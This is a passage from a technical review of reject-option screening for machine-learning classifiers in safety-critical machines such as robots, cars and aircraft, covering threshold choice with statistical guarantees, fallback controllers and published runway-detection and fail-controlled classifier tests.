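The medium threshold is best if an error counts as much as 100 rejections, and the strict one if it counts as much as 1,000. Each further error takes more rejections to remove. The loose threshold rejects about 5 inputs for each error it removes. Moving from loose to medium takes another 19 rejections per error, and moving from medium to strict takes 200. Chow proved the general result, restated in *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), that under the optimal rule the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the cutoff. At a cutoff of 1%, rejecting 100 more inputs removes about one error.

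Costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that disengages itself. Instead of setting costs, designers can set a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which accepts inputs with an error probability below some cutoff and rejects those above it. Only the cutoff differs. Designers can therefore start from whichever number they can best defend.

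A limit on selective risk constrains the average error rate over accepted inputs, so the best rule under it usually accepts some inputs that are riskier than the limit. The loose threshold has a selective risk of 1%, but the model gets 79 (5.3%) wrong of the 1,500 inputs that this threshold accepts and the medium one would reject. As one remedy, Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute a statistical bound on the accuracy in each bin. A robot can then be programmed to act only if the bound for the current prediction's bin is high enough.

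In practice, a screen has only estimates of the error probability, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave a better trade-off between error rate and the share of inputs accepted on remote-sensing images.

### When the risk-coverage curve falls, and when it does not

To draw a risk-coverage curve, engineers sort labelled inputs from the best score to the worst and accept them one at a time. After each input, they plot the error rate among the accepted inputs (the selective risk) against the share of inputs accepted (the coverage). The example's three thresholds are the points at 95%, 80% and 50% coverage, with selective risks of 1%, 0.2% and 0.02%.

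A slightly stricter threshold lowers selective risk only if the inputs it newly rejects have a higher error rate than the accepted inputs as a whole. If the score ranks inputs by their true probability of error, selective risk never rises as coverage shrinks. With a poorer ranking, it can level off or rise, as it did in some of the tests of Gu and Easwaran's partitioning tree. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The error rate was 10% with softmax confidence and above 20% with a score based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

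Some curves never approach zero because the model makes errors with the highest possible confidence. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. On ordinary test digits, a confidence threshold that accepted about 90% of the images let no errors through. They then added 31,460 characters from other alphabets and counted any prediction for these as wrong. With the threshold at its maximum of 1, the screen accepted 5,644 images, of which 343 were not digits. No threshold could therefore reduce the selective risk below 6.1%.

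The left end of any measured curve is also noisy. If the component gets the best-scoring input wrong, the curve starts at an error rate of 100%.

### What one number hides

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Franc and colleagues explain that this equals the system's expected selective risk when its coverage is picked at random. A real system runs at one threshold, where the screen with the better area may perform worse. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes in one of its experiments that a rejection policy that is better at 50% to 70% coverage but worse at 80% can still have the better area.

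The area under the risk-coverage curve also weights errors very unequally. With inputs ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank j adds 1/k to the selective risk when k inputs are accepted, for every k from j upwards. Its total weight among N inputs is therefore roughly ln(N/j). With 10,000 inputs, an error at rank 100 counts about 20 times as much as one at rank 8,000, so a few confident errors can determine the result.

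Subtracting the area of a perfect ranking was meant to remove the effect of the model's overall accuracy, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points to several studies showing that it does not. A newer measure averages the accepted errors as a share of all inputs, which is the residual hazard averaged over all thresholds. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows that for a model with accuracy p, this measure equals

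p(1 − p)(1 − A) + (1 − p)²/2,

where A is the probability that the score rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct prediction. When comparing two scores for the same model, p is fixed, so the newer measure always ranks them in the same order as A does. It adds no independent evidence, and neither measure describes performance at the chosen threshold.

### What limits a selective classifier

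A perfect score would rank every correct prediction above every error. In the example, it could accept 9,800 inputs without an error. Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap as the difference in accuracy between this ideal and a real screen at a given coverage. At 95% coverage, the example's gap is 1 percentage point.

They prove that the gap is at most the sum of several terms, including one for labels that nobody could predict from the features, one for models too simple for the task, and one for errors in ranking. Measuring the gap on a finite test set adds random variation, and imperfect training or a change in the data can widen the gap. The terms interact, so the sum does not show how much of a particular gap comes from each cause.

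The experiments changed one factor at a time. More expressive networks came closer to the ideal on two image datasets, and images whose labels people disagreed about had worse curves. Of the scores compared, the average of five separately trained networks reduced the gap to the ideal most, because averaging changes the order of the predictions. Sorting confidences into a few bins and giving each bin a single value can make things worse, because the screen can no longer rank the inputs within a bin.

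Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test for errors in how a model ranks inputs. Engineers train a second model to predict whether the first will be wrong. If it predicts this better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve. An uncertainty wrapper that uses a rain sensor could predict errors better, for example, because the original model never receives the sensor's reading.

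### Stricter thresholds leave less evidence

A stricter threshold leaves fewer accepted inputs for estimating the error rate. The table gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate at each threshold. The calculation is the same as for a leaf of an uncertainty wrapper, and it treats each threshold as if the designers had fixed it before they saw the data.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accepted errors | Selective risk | 95% upper bound | Bound divided by observed rate |
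|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 95 of 9,500 | 1.00% | 1.19% | 1.2 |
| Medium | 80% | 16 of 8,000 | 0.20% | 0.30% | 1.5 |
| Strict | 50% | 1 of 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.095% | 4.7 |

The observed rate falls by a factor of 50 from the loose threshold to the strict one, but the bound falls only by a factor of about 12. An even stricter threshold that accepted 1,000 inputs without an error would have a bound of 0.30%, the same as the medium threshold's. It would reject another 70% of all inputs without providing better evidence of safety.

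If the component makes no errors on n accepted inputs, the upper bound on its error rate for accepted inputs is about 3/n. Supporting an error rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 accepted inputs with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error. At 50% coverage, the designers would need to collect about 60,000 inputs to get 30,000 accepted ones. These figures again assume independent inputs.

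Coverage is much easier to measure, because every input counts towards it and nobody has to label them. If 8,000 of 10,000 inputs are accepted, the true coverage is at least 79.3%, at the same 95% confidence.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Choosing the loosest threshold whose observed selective risk is within the limit often lets the risk exceed that limit on new inputs. Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. In each trial, they drew 200 artificial calibration points, chose a threshold this way for a limit of 5%, and tested it on 5,000 new points. The selective risk exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of the trials, depending on how common errors were. This happens because the loosest threshold that passes tends to be one that passed by luck.

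An upper bound on the error rate helps, but the designers also have to account for how many thresholds they tried, since each one adds another bound that could be too low. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance that any bound is too low by the number of thresholds tried.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure uses a binary search to limit the number of candidate thresholds. It first places the threshold near the middle of the sorted inputs and calculates the exact bound on the error rate. If the bound is below the limit, the procedure tries a looser threshold next; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. For 10,000 inputs, the search takes 14 steps, so the procedure assigns each bound one-fourteenth of the allowed probability of failure.

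A test of the procedure on CIFAR-10 used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to evaluate it, with an allowed failure probability of 0.1%. For an error-rate limit of 1%, the threshold accepted 78.6% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92%. For a limit of 5%, it accepted 96.0%, with an error rate of 4.86%.

Correcting for only 14 thresholds is safe if the true selective risk falls steadily as the threshold becomes stricter. If it does not, early results can steer the search towards a threshold that merely looks good. Zhou and Wang correct for every candidate instead. In the example, the upper bounds would be as follows, with an overall confidence of 95%:

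| Threshold | Fixed in advance | Best of 3 | 14-step search | Any of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1.19% | 1.24% | 1.31% | 1.53% |
| Medium | 0.30% | 0.34% | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| Strict | 0.095% | 0.12% | 0.16% | 0.30% |

With a limit of 0.5%, the medium threshold passes unless the designers searched all 10,000 candidates.

They can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of data and testing it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which screens answers to mathematical problems, proves guarantees for both approaches. If the designers in the example used half their data for each step and the error rates stayed the same, the medium threshold would accept 4,000 inputs from the second half, with 8 errors. The bound would be 0.36%, lower than after a full search but slightly higher than if they had compared only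 three thresholds on all the data.

The choice of bound also affects how many inputs can be accepted. Zhou and Wang compared the exact binomial bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that applies to any loss with a limited range. With 200 calibration points, a 10% limit and an overall confidence of 90%, the exact bound needs at least 73 accepted points, all without errors, to approve a threshold. Hoeffding's inequality needs 380, more than the 200 available, so it could not approve any threshold even for a perfect screen. In a test where 10% of inputs were errors, the exact bound accepted 54.5% of inputs at a limit of 10%, and none of the 100 trials broke the limit. At a limit of 5%, it accepted only 0.8% on average. The uncorrected method accepted 84.7% at that limit, but broke it in 49% of the trials.

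Other recent methods extend conformal prediction to selective risk. The original version of conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, and selective risk can rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) removes this requirement. It uses the fact that selective risk is at most α exactly when

Pr(error and accepted) − α × Pr(accepted) ≤ 0.

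This replaces a ratio with an average, which is easier to bound. With α = 0.5%, the medium threshold in the example gives 16 − 40 = −24 over the 10,000 inputs, so it passes on the observed data. The loose threshold gives 95 − 47.5 = 47.5 and fails. The guarantee must also allow for how much the chosen threshold could change if one data point were different.

A screen can satisfy any limit on selective risk by accepting very little. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore also guarantee a minimum coverage and a minimum usefulness, defined as the value of the accepted predictions minus a penalty for the rejections. Their method splits the data into three parts, one for training, one for fixing the candidate thresholds, and one for a final check, which is used only once. If no candidate meets all the requirements, the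 method returns "infeasible". On one image task, it guaranteed a coverage 22 percentage points higher than a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality, but on another the simpler method did better. The guarantee does not cover changes in the data after the check.

### Two scores make a surface

A screen with separate thresholds for familiarity and the model's confidence, such as Gu and Easwaran's, can reach the same coverage in many ways. Suppose one pair of thresholds rejects 1,900 of the 10,000 inputs for low confidence and 100 for being unfamiliar, while another pair rejects 500 and 1,500 for the same reasons. Both accept 80%, but they probably let through different numbers of errors. Selective risk therefore depends on both thresholds, and designers have to choose them together.

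*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) summarises the surface by the lowest selective risk at each coverage. By this measure, two scores can never do worse than one, because setting one threshold low enough switches that score off. The paper therefore calls the result an optimistic bound. Choosing the best pair of thresholds from a grid of 100 values each also means trying 10,000 pairs, so it needs the same correction as a full search in the table above.

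The best point also depends on what the test data contain. If all 10,000 inputs are familiar, rejecting inputs for being unfamiliar removes few errors, and a search for the lowest risk will set that threshold so low that it rejects almost nothing. The screen would offer little protection against the parked trolley. Designers can add unfamiliar inputs to the test data, but the proportion they add will affect the thresholds chosen. They could instead set the familiarity threshold first, for example to reject 1% of normal inputs, and use the labelled data only to choose the confidence threshold.

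### How many predictions are safe enough to use

In *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms Into Safety-Critical Systems*, Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022) treat the two kinds of error differently. Their example is a detector for attacks on a car's internal network. They consider a missed attack dangerous but a false alarm mainly a nuisance, so they count every "attack" prediction as safe to use. They count a "no attack" prediction as safe only if its score lies outside a grey area where missed attacks are concentrated.

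Their algorithm widens the grey area until missed attacks outside it make up at most 1% of all predictions. They derived this limit from a safety analysis of the car. The share of predictions outside the grey area is the "sufficiently safe prediction rate", and the rest is the "no prediction rate".

In tests of 12 detection algorithms on nine sets of network data, 43 of the 108 combinations had more than 90% of their predictions safe enough to use. The share of usable predictions depended on both the number of missed attacks and how widely their scores were scattered. One detector missed attacks in only 1.97% of its predictions, but their scores were so scattered that 48.7% of all predictions were unusable. Another missed attacks in 6.58%, but most of these had similar scores, so more than 90% of its predictions remained usable.

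The rate can be misleading without other figures. One detector labelled everything an attack and scored 100%, although only 31% of its predictions were right. The 1% limit is also a share of all predictions, so in one dataset, where only 3.3% of the records were attacks, a detector could miss almost a third of the attacks and stay within the limit. The algorithm fits the grey area to the same labelled scores that it then counts, so the result has the weakness that Zhou and Wang found in uncorrected thresholds, though the large datasets make it less severe.

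### Who bears the rejections

The overall figures of 80% coverage and a 0.2% error rate don't show how the screen performs in each condition. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 inputs in the example come from rainy nights, and the medium threshold accepts only 30 of them. Coverage is then 10% on rainy nights and 82% the rest of the time. If all 30 accepted predictions are right, the observed error rate on rainy nights is zero, but the upper bound is 9.5%.

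Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, found this pattern in practice. They trained a second network to predict from an image alone whether the first would have a high loss on it, meaning that it would give the right class a low probability. This input screen accepted 63% of the test images in a set of ten kinds of clothing, with 1,000 images of each. Their published counts give the coverage for each kind:

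| Clothing | Accepted | Error rate without the screen | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Pullover | 35% | 19% | 4% |
| Shirt | 23% | 36% | 25% |
| Coat | 11% | 26% | 29% |

The screen rejected 89% of the coats, and the model did slightly worse on those that remained.

On German traffic signs, the screen rejected every image from three of the 43 classes. Each of the three made up less than 1% of the data, so losing them barely changed the overall coverage. A car with this screen would have to rely on its fallback every time it met one of those signs.

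The input screen also rejected far more signs than a threshold on softmax confidence did, 44.7% against 14.8%. The misclassified signs it accepted made up 2.1% of all images, compared with 2.3% for the confidence threshold. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted images, was 3.8% for the input screen and 2.7% for the confidence threshold. Scholz and colleagues stress that their screen caught some errors made with high confidence, which a confidence threshold accepts by design. The total number of errors does not justify the extra rejections, but catching high-confidence errors could if those errors are especially dangerous.

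*Not Just How Much, But Where* recommends reporting the share of accepted critical cases that the model misses. This figure should be reported with the share of critical cases the screen accepts, because a screen could lower the miss rate by rejecting nearly all critical cases.

A single threshold can also leave very different error rates in different groups. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images with a limit of 20% on selective risk. Fakes that had passed as real made up at most 2% of the accepted images for two of the generators, but between 23% and 30% for two others. In a separate test with artificial data, they set thresholds on three groups and applied them to three new ones. A single threshold for all groups broke its 10% limit in 27% of trials. When they calculated a threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest, violations fell to 1% of trials, but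 average coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Each group had few calibration points, and the hardest group determined the threshold for all the others.

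## What happens to rejected inputs, and what screening achieves in tests

Rejecting an input replaces a possibly wrong answer with a missing one, which helps only if the rest of the system can cope without it. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), compare three industries. A car that cannot read a traffic sign can usually wait for a clearer view, as long as it recognises the sign early enough to brake. Railway components exchange messages in fixed cycles, and the system already treats a component that stays silent for many cycles as faulty and stops it safely. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its other systems have to work around the missing answer.

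A fail-controlled classifier is one that can answer correctly, answer wrongly or reject. The aim is to turn wrong answers into rejections, not to make the model right more often. In the invented robot example with 1,000 inputs, the four possible outcomes are:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Rejected | 166 | 34 | 200 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

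Accuracy, measured as the share of all inputs that receive a correct answer, falls from 95% to 78.4%. Khokhar and colleagues judge such a trade-off by the share of errors that the screen removes, here 34/50 (68%), and the share of rejections that were errors, here 34/200 (17%). A perfect screen scores 100% on both. Rejecting 200 inputs at random would score 20% and 5%.

### What takes over

The simplest fallback is a safe stop, which suits machines that are harmless when they stand still. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* describes a robot arm that shares a production hall with workers and stops when ceiling cameras detect a person. The dangerous error is to miss someone, because the arm then keeps moving. A conventional motion detector therefore runs alongside the neural network to catch people the network might miss because of their pose, clothing or load.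 The motion detector runs all the time, so it can help even when no screen has flagged a problem, though it could miss a person who keeps still.

Machines that cannot just stop need a second controller. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, has three parts: a high-performance controller that engineers do not fully trust, a simple controller that they can analyse, and a monitor that switches between them. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neural networks that control an inverted pendulum and a small rover. The network runs under Linux in one isolated part of a chip. The monitor, the simple controller and the connections to sensors and motors run in another part, under an operating system with predictable timing. The simple controller should therefore keep working after a crash, a delay or an intrusion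 on the network's side.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. For a pendulum balanced upright, the region of attraction is the range of angles and speeds from which the controller is certain to bring it back. As an invented example, suppose the limit is a lean of 12 degrees and the pendulum can lean 2 degrees further between two checks. The monitor must then switch at 10 degrees. For simple systems, engineers can calculate a region that certainly lies inside the true one. The rover's surroundings are too complicated for that, so Nesti and colleagues set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles.

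This kind of monitor checks the state of the machine rather than the familiarity of the input. It reacts when a rover gets too close to a wall, regardless of why the network steered it there. An input screen can react before a wrong command has moved anything, but it misses errors on inputs that look normal. The two work well together, and Gu and Easwaran's laboratory intended its screen for an architecture of this type. Nesti and colleagues leave checks for unfamiliar inputs to future work.

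A person can review rejected inputs one at a time only where decisions are slow. At ten predictions a second, a screen that rejects 10% of inputs produces 60 rejections a minute. At that rate, the person has to take over the whole task, and an automatic fallback has to keep the machine safe until they do.

### Counting the fallback's failures

The hazard that remains with a screen has two sources: errors that the screen accepts, and rejected inputs that the fallback handles badly. If both do equal harm, then

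hazard = residual hazard + (1 − coverage) × q,

where q is the fallback's failure rate on rejected inputs. Without the screen, the hazard would be the model's whole error rate, which equals residual hazard plus safety gain. The screen therefore makes the system safer only if

q < safety gain/(1 − coverage).

The right-hand side is the share of rejected inputs that the component would have gotten wrong. In the robot example, the fallback has to fail on fewer than 17% of rejected inputs.

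A safe stop in an empty room meets this requirement easily, but the requirement gets stricter as the threshold rises, as the invented example of 10,000 inputs and three thresholds shows. Each total is the sum of the errors on accepted inputs and the expected fallback failures.

| Threshold | Accepted errors | Rejected inputs | Total if the fallback fails on 1% | Total if it fails on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
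| None | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Loose | 95 | 500 | 100 | 95.5 |
| Medium | 16 | 2,000 | 36 | 18 |
| Strict | 1 | 5,000 | 51 | 6 |

If the fallback fails on 1% of rejected inputs, the strict threshold is more dangerous than the medium one, even though it lets only one error through. This follows Chow's rule, with the fallback's failure rate in place of the ratio of the two costs.

The relevant failure rate is the fallback's rate on rejected inputs, which can be much higher than its average. If fog triggers the rejection and the fallback uses the same camera, the fallback also receives foggy images. Testing the fallback on ordinary inputs would not reveal this problem.

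### From errors per decision to failures per hour

Machine-learning tests usually report errors per decision, while safety requirements for machinery often limit failures per hour. Kurzidem and colleagues needed fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). Their test set had 2,520 images with 7,532 labelled people, many of them deliberately hard to see. The network missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people, or 25.2%.

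One proposal is to combine consecutive images, though this leaves two problems unsolved. If misses are independent, the chance of missing a person in n images in a row is 0.2518ⁿ, which falls below 10⁻⁵ at n = 9.

One problem is that the result, about 4 in a million, is the chance of failure per group of nine images, not per hour. At an assumed ten images a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. If someone is always in view, the expected number of completely missed groups is about 0.016 per hour, more than 1,000 times the limit. Meeting the limit would require groups of 15 images. The system would then need up to 1.5 seconds to notice a person, who could walk 2.4 metres in that time at the team's assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second.

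The other problem, which Kurzidem and colleagues point out, is that the calculation requires independent images. Someone who crouches to tie a shoelace looks much the same in all nine images, so a network that misses them once will probably miss them again. If the network misses 1% of people in every image because of what they wear or carry, the chance of missing a person can't fall below 1%, however many images the system combines.

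Correlation also affects the hourly count in the other direction. A component that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in 10,000 gives 3.6 errors an hour. If the errors are isolated, each wrong command lasts a tenth of a second, and the machine may hardly move before the next command corrects it. If errors come in runs of 36 at the same error rate, a run occurs only once every ten hours, but it lasts 3.6 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 50 metres. To estimate the hazard per hour, engineers need to know how often runs of errors start, how long they last, and how long the machine can tolerate them.

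Showing by direct testing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, or 34 years for a single machine.

### Measuring the effect on the whole system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost in a way that can include these effects. Let S be the total safety score of everything that happens after a prediction, and M the total score for progress on the mission. Then, on average over all inputs,

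safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone),

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor),

availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor).

The simpler definitions, which use shares of inputs, are the special case where S is 0 for an accepted error and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 for a rejected correct prediction and 1 otherwise. This assumes that every error is equally dangerous and every rejection is safe.

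Guerin and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an object detector had to trigger the brakes. A monitor also stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. The team ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare.

| Scoring method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
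|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors in individual images and raised few false alarms. Over full runs, it prevented only about four of the eight accidents. It also cut driving time by 80%, because the car stayed stopped for the rest of the run after the first alarm, even a false one. If false alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of images, the first would come on average after about 15 of the 220 images in a run.

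A second test concerned a drone that had lost its position and had to land in a city. A neural network proposed landing zones, and a monitor examined each one again at higher resolution. If the monitor rejected all of them, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when the team scored each proposed zone separately, but only about a third when they scored the place finally chosen. Rejecting a good zone can be dangerous because there may be no other, and in some cases the monitor made the outcome worse. Any screen with a risky fallback would carry the same danger when it rejects a good input.

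### The runway test

Dario and colleagues applied the simpler, per-image measures to runway detection in camera images. They fine-tuned YOLOv5-n, a small object detector fast enough for real-time use, on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways. They used another 1,458 images of five other runways for validation, and tested on 2,212 images of 79 runways that appeared in neither set.

The scoring was strict. A predicted box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area that the two covered together. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. By this standard, the detector failed on 20.2% of the test images. (The paper also reports that it found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that would mean at least 21.9% errors, so the two figures probably come from slightly different settings.)

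Three checks then worked in series:

- The operating-domain check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. Besides the limits on distance and sideways angle, it allowed a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, up to 10 degrees of roll or yaw to either side, and a nose-down pitch of up to 8 degrees.
- The image check was the quantile check on brightness and three other image properties.
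- The model check looked at the numbers in the detector's last layer before the output. During training, it had stored the ranges of these numbers for groups of correct detections. It rejected a detection whose numbers lay outside all the stored ranges.

The last two columns are calculated from the three published measures. Because each measure is a share of all images, coverage is 1 − safety gain − availability cost, and selective risk is residual hazard divided by coverage.

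| Checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Operating domain and model | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72.3% | 17.6% |
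| Image and model | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 72.7% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together, the checks rejected 41% of the images and removed 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have removed 41% of the errors. The error rate fell from 20.2% across all images to 17.7% among the accepted ones, so a pilot or autopilot receiving a runway position from this system could trust it only slightly more than before.

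Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks complement one another, because their combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But checks that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern. Three random checks with the same individual rejection rates would together reject errors amounting to 8.6% of all images, compared with the 9.7% measured. The model check accounts for most of the real improvement. Of the images it rejected, 38% were errors, compared with 22% for each of the other two. Adding the image check to the other two checks lowered coverage from 72% to 59% without lowering selective risk.

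The operating-domain check should be judged more leniently, because the aircraft is not supposed to use the detector outside the landing cone, so rejecting a correct answer there is no real loss. Within the cone, the image check and the model check together accepted about 74% of images and lowered selective risk from 19.6% to 17.7%.

### Runway images with fog, blur and noise

Image checks should be most useful when images look unusual. Dario and colleagues therefore made 15 altered copies of the test set, with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The operating-domain check could not help, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. This selection shows the effect of the image check and the model check together:

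| Corruption | Errors without checks | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light defocus | 24.6% | 58% | 24% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 53% | 24% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19% | 27% |
| Light brightening | 28.1% | 16% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 67% | 41% |
| Strong frosted blur | 40.7% | 23% | 43% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.2% | too few to measure |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | undefined |

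The paper reports a residual hazard of 0.000 for six of the 15 versions, but in all six the checks rejected practically every image. That is the right response to strong noise, where four out of five answers were wrong. With light noise, however, the detector was still right 68% of the time, so the checks discarded mostly correct answers.

For the other corruptions, the checks rarely made accepted answers more reliable. Frosted blur is the most worrying case. At medium strength, it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the checks accepted two-thirds of the images, and the accepted images had a slightly higher error rate than the full set. This blur evidently changed the four image properties too little for the checks to reject most of the images.

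A screen that rejects nearly every input in fog may still work as intended, because the written operating domain excludes fog. It detects that conditions are outside the domain but doesn't pick out good predictions. The aircraft then needs another way to land. Dario and colleagues consider the current system's availability too low for safety-critical use.

### Nine designs compared

Khokhar and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Florence, describe nine ways to build a fail-controlled classifier:

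| Design | When it rejects |
|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | The model's own built-in checks fail |
| Watchdog timer | The model takes unusually long or short to answer |
| Input check | The input looks unknown |
| Output check | The highest class probability is too low |
| Safety wrapper | A monitor around the model distrusts the prediction |
| Recovery blocks | Every classifier in a sequence rejects |
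| Voting | Too few classifiers agree |
| Weighted voting | The same, but some classifiers' votes count for more |
| Stacking | A further classifier rejects after reading the others' answers |

They tested seven of these. They left out watchdog timers because their results depend on the hardware, and self-checking classifiers because common models have no suitable built-in check. In the tests, the safety wrapper rejected an input if either the input check or the output check rejected it.

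Three of the datasets were tables of measurements, and the task was to distinguish normal operation from network attacks, metro system faults or computer system errors. To create unknown inputs, the team removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data but kept them in the test data, where they made up 20%, 12% and 8% of inputs respectively. The next table gives results for a random forest, with coverage, selective risk and availability cost derived from the published rates.

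| Data | Design | Coverage | Selective risk | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | No check | 100% | 12.3% | 0% |
| | Input check | 78% | 3.3% | 12.4% |
| | Output check | 99.9% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| | Safety wrapper | 78% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| Metro faults | No check | 100% | 12.6% | 0% |
| | Input check | 87% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| | Output check | 99.9% | 12.6% | 0.1% |
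| | Safety wrapper | 87% | below 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Computer errors | No check | 100% | 6.2% | 0% |
| | Input check | 93% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| | Output check | 97% | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| | Safety wrapper | 91% | 1.5% | 4.4% |

Input screening worked far better on the metro data than in the runway test. Unknown faults made up 12% of the metro inputs and the model got 12.6% of inputs wrong, so nearly all its errors probably came from the one kind of fault missing from its training. The input check rejected all the inputs with this fault and almost no others.

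That success may not carry over to a fault nobody has seen. The input checks were supervised classifiers, which need examples of both known and unknown inputs to learn to separate them. If the unknown examples came from the same kinds of attack and fault as those in the test, the checks had an advantage they would lack in service.

The output check did badly partly because of its threshold. It rejected predictions with a probability below 80%, a value the team chose for all models after looking at the results. The random forest was nearly always more confident than that, and a single decision tree always gave a probability of 100%. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, an earlier paper by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues with the same main title, also reports results with a separate threshold for each model, set on validation data to reject about 15% of predictions. For the random forest on network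 attacks, this output check rejected 9.7% of inputs, and the forest was wrong on 87% of them. An input check based on a decision tree rejected 23.1%, and the forest was wrong on only 43% of them. Selective risk was 4.3% with the output check and 3.1% with the input check, but the input check rejected about ten times as many correct answers. On the other two datasets, the input check remained clearly better.

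With images of flowers, faces and food, the order was reversed. The team made unknown images by rotating, recolouring or adding noise to originals, generating new images, and making small changes designed to fool the model. Averaged over the three datasets, an input check in front of DenseNet121, a standard image network, rejected 3.2% of images and left a selective risk of 18.7%. An output check on the same network rejected 32.7% and left a selective risk of 7.6%.

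The published image results contradict each other, though. In a separate test on unknown images alone, this input check reportedly rejected between 83% and 99% of them. Since unknown images made up 20% of the test set, it should have rejected about 18% of all images, not 3.2%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two tests used different images.

Khokhar and colleagues recommend the input check for systems that can tolerate more rejections, and recovery blocks where accuracy matters most. Their measurements also support a narrower rule, that the input check is better when most errors come from kinds of input that the features clearly distinguish from the training data, and when the model's confidence hardly varies. It is a poor choice when the model handles many unusual inputs correctly, or fails mainly on inputs that look normal.

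The designs with several classifiers are meant to reduce the number of rejections. Recovery blocks arrange the classifiers in a chain, and an input that one classifier rejects goes to the next. A lenient classifier at the front would answer almost everything, so the team ordered the classifiers from strict to lenient. In one version, the last classifier was a decision tree that never rejected an input, so the chain answered every unknown input in the three tables. Without that tree, the chain rejected between 48% and 98% of them.

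Voting left the fewest errors overall. Stacking, unusually, increased the number of correct answers. On the metro data it came close to perfect accuracy, because its final classifier learned that a rejection by the other classifiers usually meant a fault, and output "fault" in those cases. This works when one of two classes means "something is wrong". It would not help to identify an unfamiliar traffic sign, because a rejection does not indicate which sign it is.

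### SPROUT: a wrapper that combines many signals

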